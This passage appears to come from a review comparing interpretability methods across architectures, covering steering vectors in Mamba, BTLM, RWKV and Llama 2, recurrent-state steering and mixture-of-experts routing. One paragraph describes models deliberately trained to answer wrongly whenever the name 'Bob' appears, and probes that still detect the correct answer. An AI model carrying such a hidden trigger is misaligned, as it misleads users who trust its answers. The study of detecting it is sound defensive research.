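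Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) made the most closely matched comparison between architectures in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size, both trained on the same text collection and the same chat data. For each of seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, they computed a pattern vector at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions.

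Steering worked in both Mamba and BTLM and was strongest in the middle layers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. In a second comparison, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 but more steadily. These differences are weak evidence about architecture because Paulo and colleagues did not scale the vectors to a common length. A smaller response could just mean that the vector was shorter relative to the length needed to steer that model.

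Paulo and colleagues also tested detection, using Mamba and BTLM models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In both models, probes trained on prompts with "Alice" instead could still pick out the correct answer in the "Bob" prompts, with an AUC above 0.7 even on harder questions. As with images, this measures separability, not whether distractors tilt the vectors more in one architecture than in the other.

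In a recurrent model, concepts can be read and steered in the state as well as in the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues could steer through the state, but steering through both at once had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compared the state and the residual stream in three generations of Mamba. In Mamba-2, the state alone revealed intermediate concepts better than the residual stream did in all six groups of tasks. In Mamba-3, steering the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while steering both together never did. A comparison based only on the residual stream could therefore miss a concept that a recurrent model stores in its state.

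Another problem arises in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each activation to a few of many subnetworks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that changing an activation at one layer can change which subnetworks later layers use. A small step along a concept vector might therefore change the output abruptly, and it would be hard to separate the concept's effect from the effect of switching subnetworks.
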